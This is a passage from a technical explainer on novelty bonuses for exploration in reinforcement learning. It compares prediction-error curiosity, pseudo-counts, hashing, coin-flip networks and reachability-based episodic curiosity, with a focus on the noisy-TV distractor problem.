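# Count-based, episodic and reachability novelty bonuses as alternatives to prediction-error curiosity

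## Why does prediction-error curiosity get stuck, and what must an alternative do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (such as a video game frame), chooses an action and gets back a number called the reward. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward it collects. Later rewards count for less in this total because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1.

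Learning from rewards works when they come often. It tends to fail when they are sparse, because an agent that has never received a reward has nothing to learn from. The usual example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of locked rooms, keys and traps. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves that room once every few million.

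A common remedy is to let the agent pay itself. It adds a bonus, also known as an intrinsic reward, to the task reward that comes from the environment. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the standard form, which in words is

r = task reward + β × bonus

where β sets how much the bonus counts. The agent now has something to pursue before it has found the task reward even once.

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction-error curiosity, which rewards an agent for surprise. A model inside the agent predicts the next observation, and the bonus is the size of the model's error. Because the model predicts familiar places well and unfamiliar places badly, an agent that seeks out errors will seek out unfamiliar places. But some things stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them. The standard example is the "noisy TV", a television showing random images, where a curious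 agent may stay indefinitely.

Several later methods reward novelty instead of surprise. They count how often the agent has seen something, keep a memory of the current episode (one run of the task), or estimate how many steps separate the current observation from remembered ones. It is unclear whether any of them removes the television problem or only moves it to a different component.

### Two bonuses built on prediction error

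Predicting raw pixels is a bad basis for curiosity even in an environment without a television. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict each leaf's position exactly, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching the leaves, even though they are irrelevant to anything it does.

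Their answer is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, which throws away most of the image before it predicts anything. One network turns each observation s into a short vector φ(s), its embedding. An inverse dynamics model then takes the embeddings of two consecutive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on that guess shapes the embedding: it has to hold whatever reveals the action, and nothing pushes it to hold the leaves. Next, a forward model takes the current embedding and the action and predicts the next embedding, which gives a vector φ̂. The bonus is the error of that prediction,

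bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(next observation) − φ(next observation)‖²

with η a scaling constant.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a 3D maze with a goal 270 steps from the start. The ICM agent always reached it, while an ordinary agent never did. They then replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The ICM agent still got a perfect score, but a version that predicted pixels struggled, although it had managed the same maze without noise. So the filter works, at least against noise that the agent's actions don't affect.

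Random Network Distillation, or RND, changes the prediction problem altogether. It uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it maps an observation x to a vector f(x). The predictor network learns to reproduce that vector, and its training data are the observations that the agent has gathered so far. The bonus is the remaining error,

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

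which is small for images like those already in the training data and larger for unfamiliar ones.

Nothing here concerns the future. Take a coin toss. A model that must predict the outcome stays wrong about half the time forever. RND only has to process the picture of heads or the picture of tails once it has appeared, and after enough tosses it knows both. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and an optimiser that fails to find the best fit. RND removes the randomness and the lack of capacity by construction, since the target is deterministic and the predictor can in principle copy it. (The exploration agent Never Give Up later reused this error as a multiplier on a different bonus.)

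On Montezuma's Revenge, RND finished with a mean score of 8,152, against 400 for a bonus based on predicting the next observation's features. The agent with the predictive bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not know which room it would be in after the next step. This uncertainty could keep prediction error high at the doorway, just as random images on a television would.

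### The television in the maze

The noisy TV began as a thought experiment. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) had run curious agents on dozens of games without seeing the effect, so they built an environment to produce it. They described this work in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, published a few months before some of the same researchers published the RND paper.

The environment was a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The task reward was +1 for reaching the goal and zero otherwise. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus added, agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel.

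The experiment tested two forms of curiosity that predict the embedding of the next observation, one using ICM's inverse-dynamics embedding and the other using the output of a fixed random network. (The second is not RND, because it still has to predict what comes next.) The television drastically slowed learning for both, though in long enough runs some agents did come to reach the goal consistently. The often-repeated story of an agent stuck at the screen forever therefore slightly overstates the result.

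ICM's filter helped little here because the agent's own actions change the channel. To infer from two consecutive frames that the action was "change channel", the inverse dynamics model has to detect that the picture on the screen changed, so the embedding must retain some information about the picture. Because the filter keeps information relevant to the agent's actions, it lets this noise through.

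Hou and colleagues found a similar result more recently in a simple simulation of a car on a hill, where they added an action that returned a random observation. Curiosity with inverse-dynamics features covered 91% of the possible states without the noisy action and 13% with it. RND's coverage fell from 46% to 28%. They still describe robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem.

Such traps can also occur without anyone adding them deliberately. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes to rob banks, which reappear in random places whenever the car leaves a maze and returns. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found that an agent driven only by inverse-dynamics curiosity repeatedly left and re-entered the maze, dropping dynamite as it went. Its game score rose because banks sometimes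 reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered dropped sharply.

Any bonus is a proxy for useful exploration. The designer wants the agent to cover new ground and find the goal, but the agent maximises the bonus, which usually rises when the agent does these things but also rises at a distractor, without useful exploration.

### Noise and ignorance

A prediction error can come from too little data or from randomness in the outcome. More data helps only with the first, which is called epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty. The second is called aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty.

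Mavor-Parker and colleagues set this out with a standard decomposition of the expected squared error:

total error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of the next observation around its average. Bias is the gap between that average and what the model predicts on average. Variance is how much the prediction depends on the particular data the model trained on, and it is the part that shrinks with more experience. A curious agent should look for high variance, but it can directly observe only the total prediction error.

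A small grid world from Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, puts numbers on this. The grid has 900 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the other half shows 200 fresh coin flips on every visit. For a coin flip coded as 0 or 1, the best possible guess is 0.5, which misses by 0.5 every time. The distance between the best guess and what appears is therefore

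√(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07

and it stays there for good. On the learnable half the error can fall towards zero. An agent that collects prediction error as its bonus thus earns less and less in the half where it could learn something, and about 7.07 per step in the half where it cannot.

The prediction-error agent accordingly stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps. At the end, its model's average error on that half was 7.11, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

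Bhaskara and Wang also ran RND twice in the same grid, changing only the input to the bonus. When the input was the pixel patterns, the agent got stuck on the noise and the final error was 6.84. When the input was the agent's position on the grid, the error was 2.22, slightly better than random wandering.

One way to fix prediction-error curiosity is to keep the prediction and correct for noise. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate the irreducible error and subtract it, which reduced the final error to 1.86. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also subtract an estimate of the noise, though they concede that the subtraction may not be clean. Hou and colleagues reward the model's improvement instead of its error. Count-based and memory-based methods drop prediction instead.

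### Four distractors and one test

"Noisy TV" covers several situations that a bonus may handle very differently. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) had watched an ICM agent in a 3D maze waste its time firing a gun. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, they separated three noisy-TV situations by filling the lower right quarter of the agent's view with different kinds of content. A fourth case, the clock, contains no randomness.

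- A finite set of random images. The agent has an action that switches the screen to a random picture from a fixed set; Savinov and colleagues used 3, 10 or 30 pictures of animals. Nobody can predict the next picture, but every picture comes back.
- Endless noise that the agent does not control. Every pixel on the screen takes a fresh random value at every step, whatever the agent does.
- Endless action-triggered noise. The screen shows the same kind of random pixels, but the pattern changes only when the agent takes a particular action.
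- A clock. A counter somewhere in the observation goes up by one at each step. A forward model can learn to predict it perfectly, and yet no observation ever occurs twice.

Whether a finite set of novel states acts like an endless one depends on how long training lasts. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an action that replaced the next frame with pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs. Although this set is finite, it trapped agents using RND as well as those using inverse-dynamics curiosity. They suggest that RND remains vulnerable when the trap contains many novel states.

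The test for any bonus is a comparison. Does the bonus for staying at the distractor fall below the bonus for moving on? The bonus at the television does not have to reach zero. It has to lose to the alternative, and the alternative often begins with a dull walk. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the television pays a steady bonus of b per step. Staying forever is worth b/(1 − γ). Suppose also that leaving means crossing k familiar steps that pay nothing, after which a new region pays c per step. Leaving is then worth γᵏ × c/(1 − γ), and it wins only if

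c > b/γᵏ

With γ = 0.99 and a walk of 100 steps, the bonus in the new region has to be about 2.7 times the television's. A bonus may also pass the test only after most of the training run has been wasted, which is a large part of Hou and colleagues' criticism of earlier methods that try to filter out noise.

### Why counting looks promising, and what threatens it

The simplest novelty bonus is based on a visit count. If the agent has seen an observation n times, the bonus is 1/√n. This doesn't require predicting what comes next, so an unpredictable future cannot inflate the bonus. Savinov and colleagues argue similarly for episodic memory, saying that comparing the present with the past is easier than predicting the future.

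A count-based bonus works when the set of images is finite. Suppose the agent stands still and switches randomly among 30 pictures. After 3,000 switches it has seen each one about 100 times, so each now gives a bonus of about 1/√100 = 0.1, while a corridor it has never entered gives 1. The random order of the pictures doesn't affect the counts, but it would keep a prediction-error bonus high even after 3,000 switches.

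Endless noise defeats bonuses based on visit counts. A patch of only 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰, whereas most of the RND experiments ran for about two billion frames and the largest for 16 billion. The patch will practically never repeat a pattern, so the visit count n is 1 at every step and the bonus stays at its maximum as long as the agent watches. Pathak and colleagues warned in 2017 that the moving leaves cause this problem for count-based bonuses too. Even without a distractor, Burda and colleagues point out, an agent that sees the world through images will visit most states at most once.

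Counting does worse than prediction on the clock. A forward model learns to predict the clock, so its bonus fades, but an exact-count bonus never does because every tick produces a new observation.

Counting positions on a map would avoid most of this, but an agent that learns from images has no map. A good count is also not enough by itself. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, an agent with exact visit counts ended with an error of 5.59 on the learnable half, much higher than the error from random wandering. They note that it spread its visits broadly, regardless of whether there was anything to learn in a cell. The agent's model therefore learned poorly, but the agent was not stuck.

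For images, a novelty bonus has to treat some observations as the same even though their pixels differ. Pseudo-counts do this with a density model, which assigns a probability to each observation given those seen so far. Reachability methods use a network that estimates the distance in steps between observations, and Never Give Up and its successor Agent57 use an embedding. Whether the agent gets stuck at a distractor that keeps producing new frames depends mostly on how the density model, network or embedding treats those frames.

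## What does a pseudo-count count, and does it lose interest in noise?

In a small environment an agent can keep an exact table of its visits, and theory says what to do with it. Strehl and Littman's 2008 method, Model-based Interval Estimation with Exploration Bonuses (MBIE-EB), has the agent estimate from experience how much reward each action brings and where it leads. The agent then works out the value V of each state x from

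V(x) = max over actions a of [ R̂(x, a) + γ × E V(x′) + β/√N(x, a) ]

Here R̂ is the average reward so far, E V(x′) is the expected value of the next state under the estimated transitions, and N(x, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state x. The bonus uses a square root because the typical error of an average over N samples is proportional to 1/√N, so the bonus is large where the estimates may still be badly wrong. A proof also limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that count-based bonuses lead to near-optimal policies even in highly random environments. Randomness does little harm as long as the table has a limited number of rows.

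With images, a table of visit counts would need an enormous number of rows. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) shrinks each Atari frame to 42 by 42 pixels with 8 levels of grey, but that still allows 8¹⁷⁶⁴ possible frames, a number with almost 1,600 digits. The agent has therefore almost never seen its current frame before, so a bonus based on visit counts is nearly the same everywhere and gives the agent little direction.

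### Reading a count off a probability

Bellemare and colleagues get around this with a density model. Call the probability it gives the current frame ρ. Now let the model train on that frame once more, and call the new probability ρ′. If the model had been keeping a table, these two numbers would have come from a count N̂ out of a total n̂, and the extra sighting would have raised both by one:

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

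The pseudo-count is the N̂ that satisfies both equations. Substituting n̂ = N̂/ρ into the equation for ρ′ gives N̂ × (ρ′/ρ − 1) = 1 − ρ′, and hence

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

When the model is a table of counts, the formula returns the true count. For example, if a frame made up 3 of the first 10 observations, then ρ = 3/10 and ρ′ = 4/11, so N̂ = 3.

The pseudo-count depends mainly on how much one more sighting of a frame changes the model's probability for it. Even a very improbable frame can have a large pseudo-count if that change is small enough. If ρ′ equals ρ, the model has nothing left to learn from the frame and N̂ is infinite. If ρ is zero, so is N̂. The formula fails if training on a frame makes it less probable, so the method needs a "learning-positive" model, one for which ρ′ is never below ρ.

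Burda and colleagues note that a pseudo-count can also be positive for a frame the agent has never seen, if the frame resembles earlier ones. The novelty bonus for a television showing random noise can shrink only if the pseudo-count generalizes in this way.

### Prediction gain

The same movement can be measured on a logarithmic scale. Bellemare and colleagues call it the prediction gain:

PG = log ρ′ − log ρ

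When ρ′ is tiny, as it is for nearly any image, the pseudo-count is approximately 1/(e^PG − 1), so a large prediction gain (PG) means a low count.

Prediction gain connects counting to an older idea about curiosity, which is to reward an agent for what it learns. Suppose the agent entertains several density models at once and weights them by how well they have done. The information gain of an observation is the amount by which it shifts those weights (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights before and after). Theorem 1 of the paper states that, for a mixture of learning-positive models,

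information gain ≤ PG ≤ 1/N̂, and also PG ≤ 1/√N̂

A bonus of 1/√N̂ is therefore never smaller than the information gain, and Bellemare and colleagues conclude that it makes an agent explore at least as much as a bonus equal to the information gain would. They also cite Kolter and Ng, who showed in 2009 that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, so rewarding only immediate information gain leads to too little exploration.

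The theorem is less reassuring about a noisy television, because it rules out a small bonus where there is much to learn but not a large bonus where there is nothing to learn.

### A chicken on a road

The paper's main demonstration uses the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. Bellemare and colleagues tracked the pseudo-counts of a rare event, the chicken reaching the top of the screen, and a common one, the chicken being at its starting position. They had the agent wait for 250,000 frames, walk up for 250,000, and then repeat both phases.

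The pseudo-count of the crossing was almost zero when the first crossing happened, and it grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings. It also rose slightly during a waiting period with no crossings, because frames with the chicken at the start and at the top share most of their pixels. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of those numbers, and the ratio between them was different.

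This is relevant to distractors because the model treated one crossing as similar to another even though the cars were in different places each time. But traffic is more orderly than a screen of random pixels, so the result may not extend to that kind of noise.

### A television of 441 pixels

We can calculate by hand how a pseudo-count responds to pure noise under a simple density model. The calculation below depends on its stated assumptions and is not an experimental result.

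In this example, noise fills the lower right quarter of the 42 by 42 frame, which is 441 pixels. At each step, each of these pixels takes one of 8 grey levels at random. The rest of the frame shows only the agent's position, and the agent has visited 10 positions equally often. The density model treats the position and each noise pixel as independent factors, keeps an exact count for each factor, and multiplies the resulting frequencies.

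Suppose a factor's present value has occurred N_i times in n frames. One more sighting changes its frequency from N_i/n to (N_i + 1)/(n + 1), which raises the logarithm by about 1/N_i − 1/n. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up:

PG = log(ρ′/ρ) ≈ Σ (1/N_i − 1/n)

Each noise pixel has shown its current grey level in about one frame out of 8, so N_i = n/8 and the pixel contributes 7/n. The 441 noise pixels together contribute 3,087/n. The position, with N_i = n/10, adds 9/n, so the prediction gain is about 3,096/n.

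After 10,000 frames, the prediction gain is 0.31, which gives a pseudo-count of about 2.8. After a million frames, the gain is 0.0031 and the pseudo-count is about 320. The pseudo-count rises even though no frame has ever repeated, since the noise alone has about 10³⁹⁸ possible patterns.

Bellemare and colleagues set the bonus in their main Atari experiments to

bonus = 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01)

where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. A frame with N̂ = 0 earns 0.5. The noisy frame earns 0.03 after 10,000 frames and about 0.003 after a million. An agent with this density model does lose interest in endless noise.

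It takes a while, though. The pseudo-count rises by about one for every 3,100 frames, and until it has risen far enough the noise drowns out real differences between places. Compare one of the 10 familiar positions with a position that the agent has visited only 10 times. After 10,000 frames the rare position earns about 0.035 and the familiar one 0.030, which is hardly a reason to go there. After a million frames the figures are 0.016 and 0.003. (A position that the agent has never visited earns the full 0.5 at any time, because one factor, and with it the whole product, has probability zero.)

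The square root that protects the agent from exploring too little also makes the bonus for noise last longer. After a million frames, 1/√N̂ is still 0.056, about 18 times the prediction gain.

### The density model decides what counts as the same

If the density model instead treats the whole noisy picture as a single symbol, as a table of exact images would, the pseudo-count fails on noise just as an exact count does. N̂ stays at zero and the bonus stays at 0.5. The television, the agent and the formula are unchanged, so this opposite result comes entirely from which pictures the density model treats as the same.

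Most practical models lie between these extremes. Bellemare and colleagues used one based on Context Tree Switching (CTS), which predicts each pixel from up to four neighbours above and to the left of it. Four neighbours with 8 grey levels each can form 4,096 combinations, and a model that always used all four would keep separate counts for each combination. By the same arithmetic, its pseudo-count would be practically zero after a million frames and only about 7 after a hundred million. CTS can also use fewer neighbours or none, and on pure noise it should gradually shift towards doing so, because the neighbours don't help predict the pixel. Its actual behaviour presumably falls between the first two rows below.

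| How the density model treats the noise | N̂ after 10,000 frames | N̂ after 1,000,000 frames | Bonus after 1,000,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel on its own | 2.8 | 320 | 0.003 |
| Each pixel given all four neighbours | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.5 |
| The whole picture as one symbol | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The paper's Proposition 1 can be used to check this result. It gives the long-run ratio between the pseudo-count and the true count for models that multiply factors, including CTS. For independent factors, the ratio depends on the sum of (1 − μ_i)/μ_i, where μ_i is the long-run frequency of factor i's current value. With the numbers above, the sum is 441 × 7 + 9 = 3,096, so the pseudo-count is n/3,096, or about 323 after a million frames, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

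However, the proposition holds only in the limit, and only for frames with a positive long-run frequency. A particular noise pattern would eventually recur, but no training run lasts for 10³⁹⁸ frames. In any real run, the true count of a noisy frame is 0 or 1, and the proposition guarantees nothing about its pseudo-count.

Bellemare and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed where the generalisation comes from. They wrote that the choice of density model "induces a particular metric over the state space", meaning that it determines which frames count as close to each other. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) criticise density-based bonuses for this reason. They argue that such a bonus can work well only when the model generalises in a way that suits the task, and the model doesn't learn this from the task. A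 CTS model can't learn that the lower right quarter of the screen is irrelevant. In the calculation above, the bonus for the noise shrinks because the television's pixels happen to be independent, which suits the model.

### A fading bonus can still win

A bonus that fades on noise may still keep the agent at the television if the bonus for everything else fades faster. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for a very small example.

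Their agent faces a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The machine also has a display that responds to button presses with random digits and colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. At the start, the agent must permanently choose whether to inspect the machine or play with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but leaves the display off. Playing keeps the display on, but reveals nothing about the alarm beyond what the agent would hear anyway.

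There are only four possible observations, so the agent cannot keep seeing new ones. The density model adds one to the count of each label and normalises, which makes the pseudo-count exactly one more than the true count. The bonus for every label shrinks towards zero, but for any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips the inspection and keeps the display running.

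A simplified version shows the reason. An agent that sees a single label T times collects a total bonus of 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + …, or about 2√T. If it spreads the same number of observations evenly over four labels, it collects about 4√T. More varied observations therefore give a larger total bonus, whether or not they carry information. After an inspection the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, so by inspecting it gains one useful fact but loses a lasting source of varied observations.

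How one adds up the bonus also matters. Viteri and colleagues show that the long-run average bonus is zero for every policy, so inspecting and playing are tied by that measure. The example is also a hard test, since the agent has nowhere else to go. In a maze with unvisited rooms, a pseudo-count that has grown large at the television would give the agent a reason to leave.

### Neural density models

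CTS is a crude model of images, so *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, in order from the top left to the bottom right.

The theory of pseudo-counts makes three demands that suit a neural network badly. The model must train on each frame exactly once and in order. Training on a frame must never lower its probability. And the prediction gain must decay in proportion to 1/n, or the pseudo-count won't grow in step with real visits. Ostrovski and colleagues found that PixelCNN could cope with frames in their original order. For the other two demands they adjusted the formula. They set negative gains to zero, kept the network's learning rate constant because that trained it most reliably, and shrank the gain by hand:

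N̂ = 1/(exp(c × PG/√n) − 1), with c = 0.1

The bonus now falls partly because the training run gets older, and this part of the decline affects new and familiar frames alike. Whether the agent prefers a television to an unexplored corridor depends on their prediction gains, since the factor c/√n is the same for both.

With a constant learning rate, the gain also never quite disappears, because the network keeps adjusting to its most recent input. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent kept returning to the right-hand side of a room with torches, which led to no reward, to "take in the sights", as Ostrovski and colleagues put it. They regard this as a benefit because large changes of scene stay mildly surprising and act as milestones. A screen of random pixels would probably also keep producing a small gain, since each new picture pulls the network's weights slightly towards itself. It is unknown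 whether that gain would be large enough to keep an agent watching, because the paper doesn't include a test with a noisy television.

### Hashing

A hash function can replace the density model in deciding which frames are the same. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) uses one to turn each state into a short code, and counts the codes. The bonus is β/√n(φ(s)), where φ(s) is the code of state s and n(φ(s)) is the number of times that code has occurred. As both Tang and colleagues and Ostrovski and colleagues note, this amounts to a density model in which a state's probability is the share of visits with its code.

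The simplest version, SimHash, multiplies the image by a matrix of random numbers and keeps only the signs of the k results as the image's code. Similar images tend to get the same code. When k is 16, there are 65,536 possible codes and very different situations may share one, but when k is several hundred, small differences between images are enough to produce a new code.

Tang and colleagues measured how code length affected the score in Frostbite, an Atari game about jumping between ice floes. The score rose from 3,326 with 16 bits to 4,683 with 256 bits, then fell to 1,117 with 512 bits. The 512-bit code registered trivial details of the image, so every state looked new and equally worth exploring, even though nobody had added noise to the game.

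SimHash is simple enough to allow a rough estimate for the television as well. Suppose the pixel values are centred on zero and equally strong across the frame, and a quarter of them are random. Any given bit then has about a 23% chance of differing between two frames from the same position. With 256 bits, the chance that the two frames share a code is about 1 in 10²⁹, so the bonus stays at its maximum. With 16 bits, the chance is about 1 in 65, and the bonus fades quickly. Shorter codes therefore resist noise better but are worse at telling places apart.

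The nearest thing to a noise test in this group of papers is in Tang and colleagues' supplement. For Montezuma's Revenge they built a hash by hand from the game's memory, using the agent's coordinates, the room number and a few other entries, and then varied a single entry:

| Entry in the hash | Score |
|---|---|
| Positions of enemies in the first two rooms | 1,672 |
| Random values in place of those positions | 3,112 |
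| Entry left out | 5,661 |

When the code includes enemy positions, the agent watches the enemies move from a distance, since each movement creates a new state, and it neglects the other rooms. Random values in the code also hurt because they split every place into many codes and slow down the counting, which fits the calculations above.

Surprisingly, real enemies did more damage than random numbers, and Tang and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that random values add novelty wherever the agent is and so don't favour any place, whereas the agent can watch enemies move only where there are enemies, so their novelty could draw it to those places. Tang and colleagues conclude more broadly that a good hash should group states by their relevance to the task and not by how they look. They could do that by hand here because they knew which byte of memory held what.

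For cases where nobody knows, they also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a binary code and reconstructs the image from it. This did well on several games. But a network that must reconstruct the picture has a reason to encode whatever is in the picture, a television included. (Never Give Up later took another route and measured similarity with a kernel on an embedding trained to ignore what the agent doesn't control.)

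### Counting with coin flips

Every time the agent visits a state, Lobel and colleagues' method flips a coin and stores the result, +1 or −1, with the state. A network then learns to predict the result from the state. The method uses no density models or codes.

The coin is fair, so the network can do no better than to output the average of the flips stored for that state. After one visit the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After three visits the average is ±1 in a quarter of cases and ±1/3 in the others, so its expected square is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3. In general the expected square after n visits is 1/n, and its square root is the count bonus. A single coin gives a very uncertain estimate, so the method flips d = 20 coins per visit and averages:

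bonus = √(‖f(s)‖²/d) ≈ 1/√N(s)

where f(s) is the network's vector of 20 outputs. This Coin Flip Network, or CFN, needs no probabilities that sum to one, and it can train on the same frame many times.

Two additions help with new states. A second network with fixed random weights contributes to the output, so an unfamiliar state starts with a pseudo-count near 1. Training also samples states with low estimated counts more often. In a grid world shown to the agent as images, the resulting bonuses closely matched the true counts after 100,000 steps, but PixelCNN gave about the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times.

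Lobel and colleagues tested CFN with noise, and it did well. In the grid world they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, and in Montezuma's Revenge they raised the probability that the game repeats the previous action. CFN's advantage over RND grew in the noisier versions. But this noise affects where the agent ends up, not what it sees. The grid still has the same 1,764 cells, and the agent returns to each of them. The theory of counting predicts good results under these conditions, and the tests provide little evidence about how CFN would handle a screen that never shows the same picture twice.

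For such a screen, the answer depends on the network's capacity. Lobel and colleagues note that a network with unlimited capacity would learn the exact inverse count of every distinct state in its data. Given endless noise, it would memorise the coin flips for each frame and give each one a count of 1. A limited network can't memorise everything, so it has to average over frames it treats alike.

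The coin-flip paper works out the case where f is linear. Such a network counts directions in the space of images instead of individual images, using the same expression as the elliptical bonuses of later episodic methods. By the paper's formula, the inverse counts of all the stored frames add up to the number of independent directions. The television described earlier has 441 noise pixels and 10 positions, which give 451 directions, so after a million frames the average inverse count is 451 in a million, equivalent to a count of about 2,200. A linear coin-flip network's bonus for the noise would fade several times sooner than that of the model with independent pixels. A deep network lies somewhere between this linear case and pure memorising. Giving priority to frames with low counts probably pushes it towards memorising, because it then trains most on the frames it rates as newest.

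Another weakness is that the method keeps past states in a buffer of limited size, so frequently visited states that drop out of it eventually look new again. Lobel and colleagues used a buffer of 20 million entries for Montezuma's Revenge to reduce the problem.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) connects the coin-flip idea to RND. Its network learns to predict random draws from a normal distribution whose mean comes from a fixed random network. The paper bounds the bonus by two terms: σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the draws, and the distance between the network and its best possible fit. If σ is zero, the method becomes RND, so RND and counting are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. But n is again the number of visits to one particular state, so the bound doesn't settle when two states should count as the same.

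### Results on Atari games

Pseudo-counts still worked well on Atari games without an added noise source such as a noisy TV. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms. After 50 million frames, Bellemare and colleagues' agent had seen 15 of them, while the same agent without a bonus had seen two. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, at a time when most published agents scored close to zero.

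They also added the bonus to A3C, a different learning algorithm, and ran it on 60 games. They counted a game as a failure if the agent did not score at least 50% more than random play. Plain A3C failed on 15 games, and A3C with the bonus, called A3C+, failed on 10. A3C+ failed on Double Dunk and Ice Hockey, which are not among the plain A3C failures listed in the paper's appendix, though the appendix names only 14 of the 15.

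The PixelCNN agent reached a higher maximum score than the CTS agent in 52 of 57 games. In Private Eye, for example, it scored about 15,800 against 8,400. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the agent using the cruder CTS model did better, with 3,706 against 2,514.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the bonus, because both agents also used a learning rule that mixes in the total reward actually collected up to the end of the episode. This lets a distant reward quickly affect how the agent values earlier decisions. Ostrovski and colleagues tested the bonus and the learning rule separately. In the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither helped much alone, and agents made rapid progress only with both, since a bonus that fades is useful only if the agent learns from it in time.

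*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) removed this kind of confusion by testing every bonus on the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to earlier Atari agents. Each run lasted 200 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, while ICM, the prediction-error bonus from Pathak and colleagues, scored barely higher than agents with no bonus. The newer bonuses did not, by themselves, outperform the older pseudo-counts. RND's much higher published score came from a different agent trained for almost two billion frames.

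The comparison doesn't clearly favour counting either. On the other six games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards, no bonus was clearly better than ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action. On Gravitar, ε-greedy won by a wide margin. Pseudo-counts from CTS usually lowered the score on games that are easy to explore. When Ali Taïga and colleagues extended training on the hard games to a billion frames, none of the bonuses benefited.

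## Does measuring novelty in steps stop the agent from switching channels?

Density models and hashes compare images by their pixels, so a television that keeps changing a quarter of the pixels is bound to affect them. Savinov and colleagues instead compare observations by their distance in time, treating one as novel only if the agent would need more than a few steps to reach it from the observations it remembers. Changing the channel takes one step, so however different the new picture looks, it isn't novel by this measure and the agent should get no bonus for it.

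The argument is sound if the agent knows the true number of steps. In practice, a neural network has to estimate that number, and it learns from whatever the agent has seen.

### How Episodic Curiosity computes its bonus

In the method, called Episodic Curiosity, an embedding network, E, turns an image into a vector of 512 numbers. A comparator network, C, takes two of these vectors and outputs a value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the two observations are probably within k steps of each other. The main results use k = 5.

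There is no complete map of which observations lead to which, so the two networks train on pairs of observations from the same episode of the agent's own experience. Pairs at most k steps apart get the label 1 (near), and pairs further apart than a set multiple of k get the label 0 (far). Training leaves out the pairs in between to keep the two classes distinct.

The basic version, EC, trains the networks once, on 2.5 million steps of random actions, before the agent starts to learn. The online version, ECO, retrains them every 720,000 steps on the agent's latest experience.

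The agent also has a memory with room for 200 embeddings, which is empty at the start of each episode. At every step the method does the following:

1. E computes the embedding e of the current observation.
2. C compares e with each embedding in the memory M, which gives one value per memory.
3. The 90th percentile of these values becomes the similarity score, C(M, e).
4. The bonus is α × (β − C(M, e)).
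5. If the bonus is above a threshold, e goes into the memory. If the memory is full, e replaces a random entry.

In the maze experiments, α was 0.03, β was 0.5 and the threshold was zero. The bonus therefore ranges from +0.015 for an observation far from everything in memory to −0.015 for a completely familiar one. The reward for reaching the goal in these mazes is 10, equal to about 667 steps at the maximum bonus.

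The threshold is necessary because the previous observation is always one step away. If the memory stored every observation, each new one would have a close neighbour in it and nothing would count as novel.

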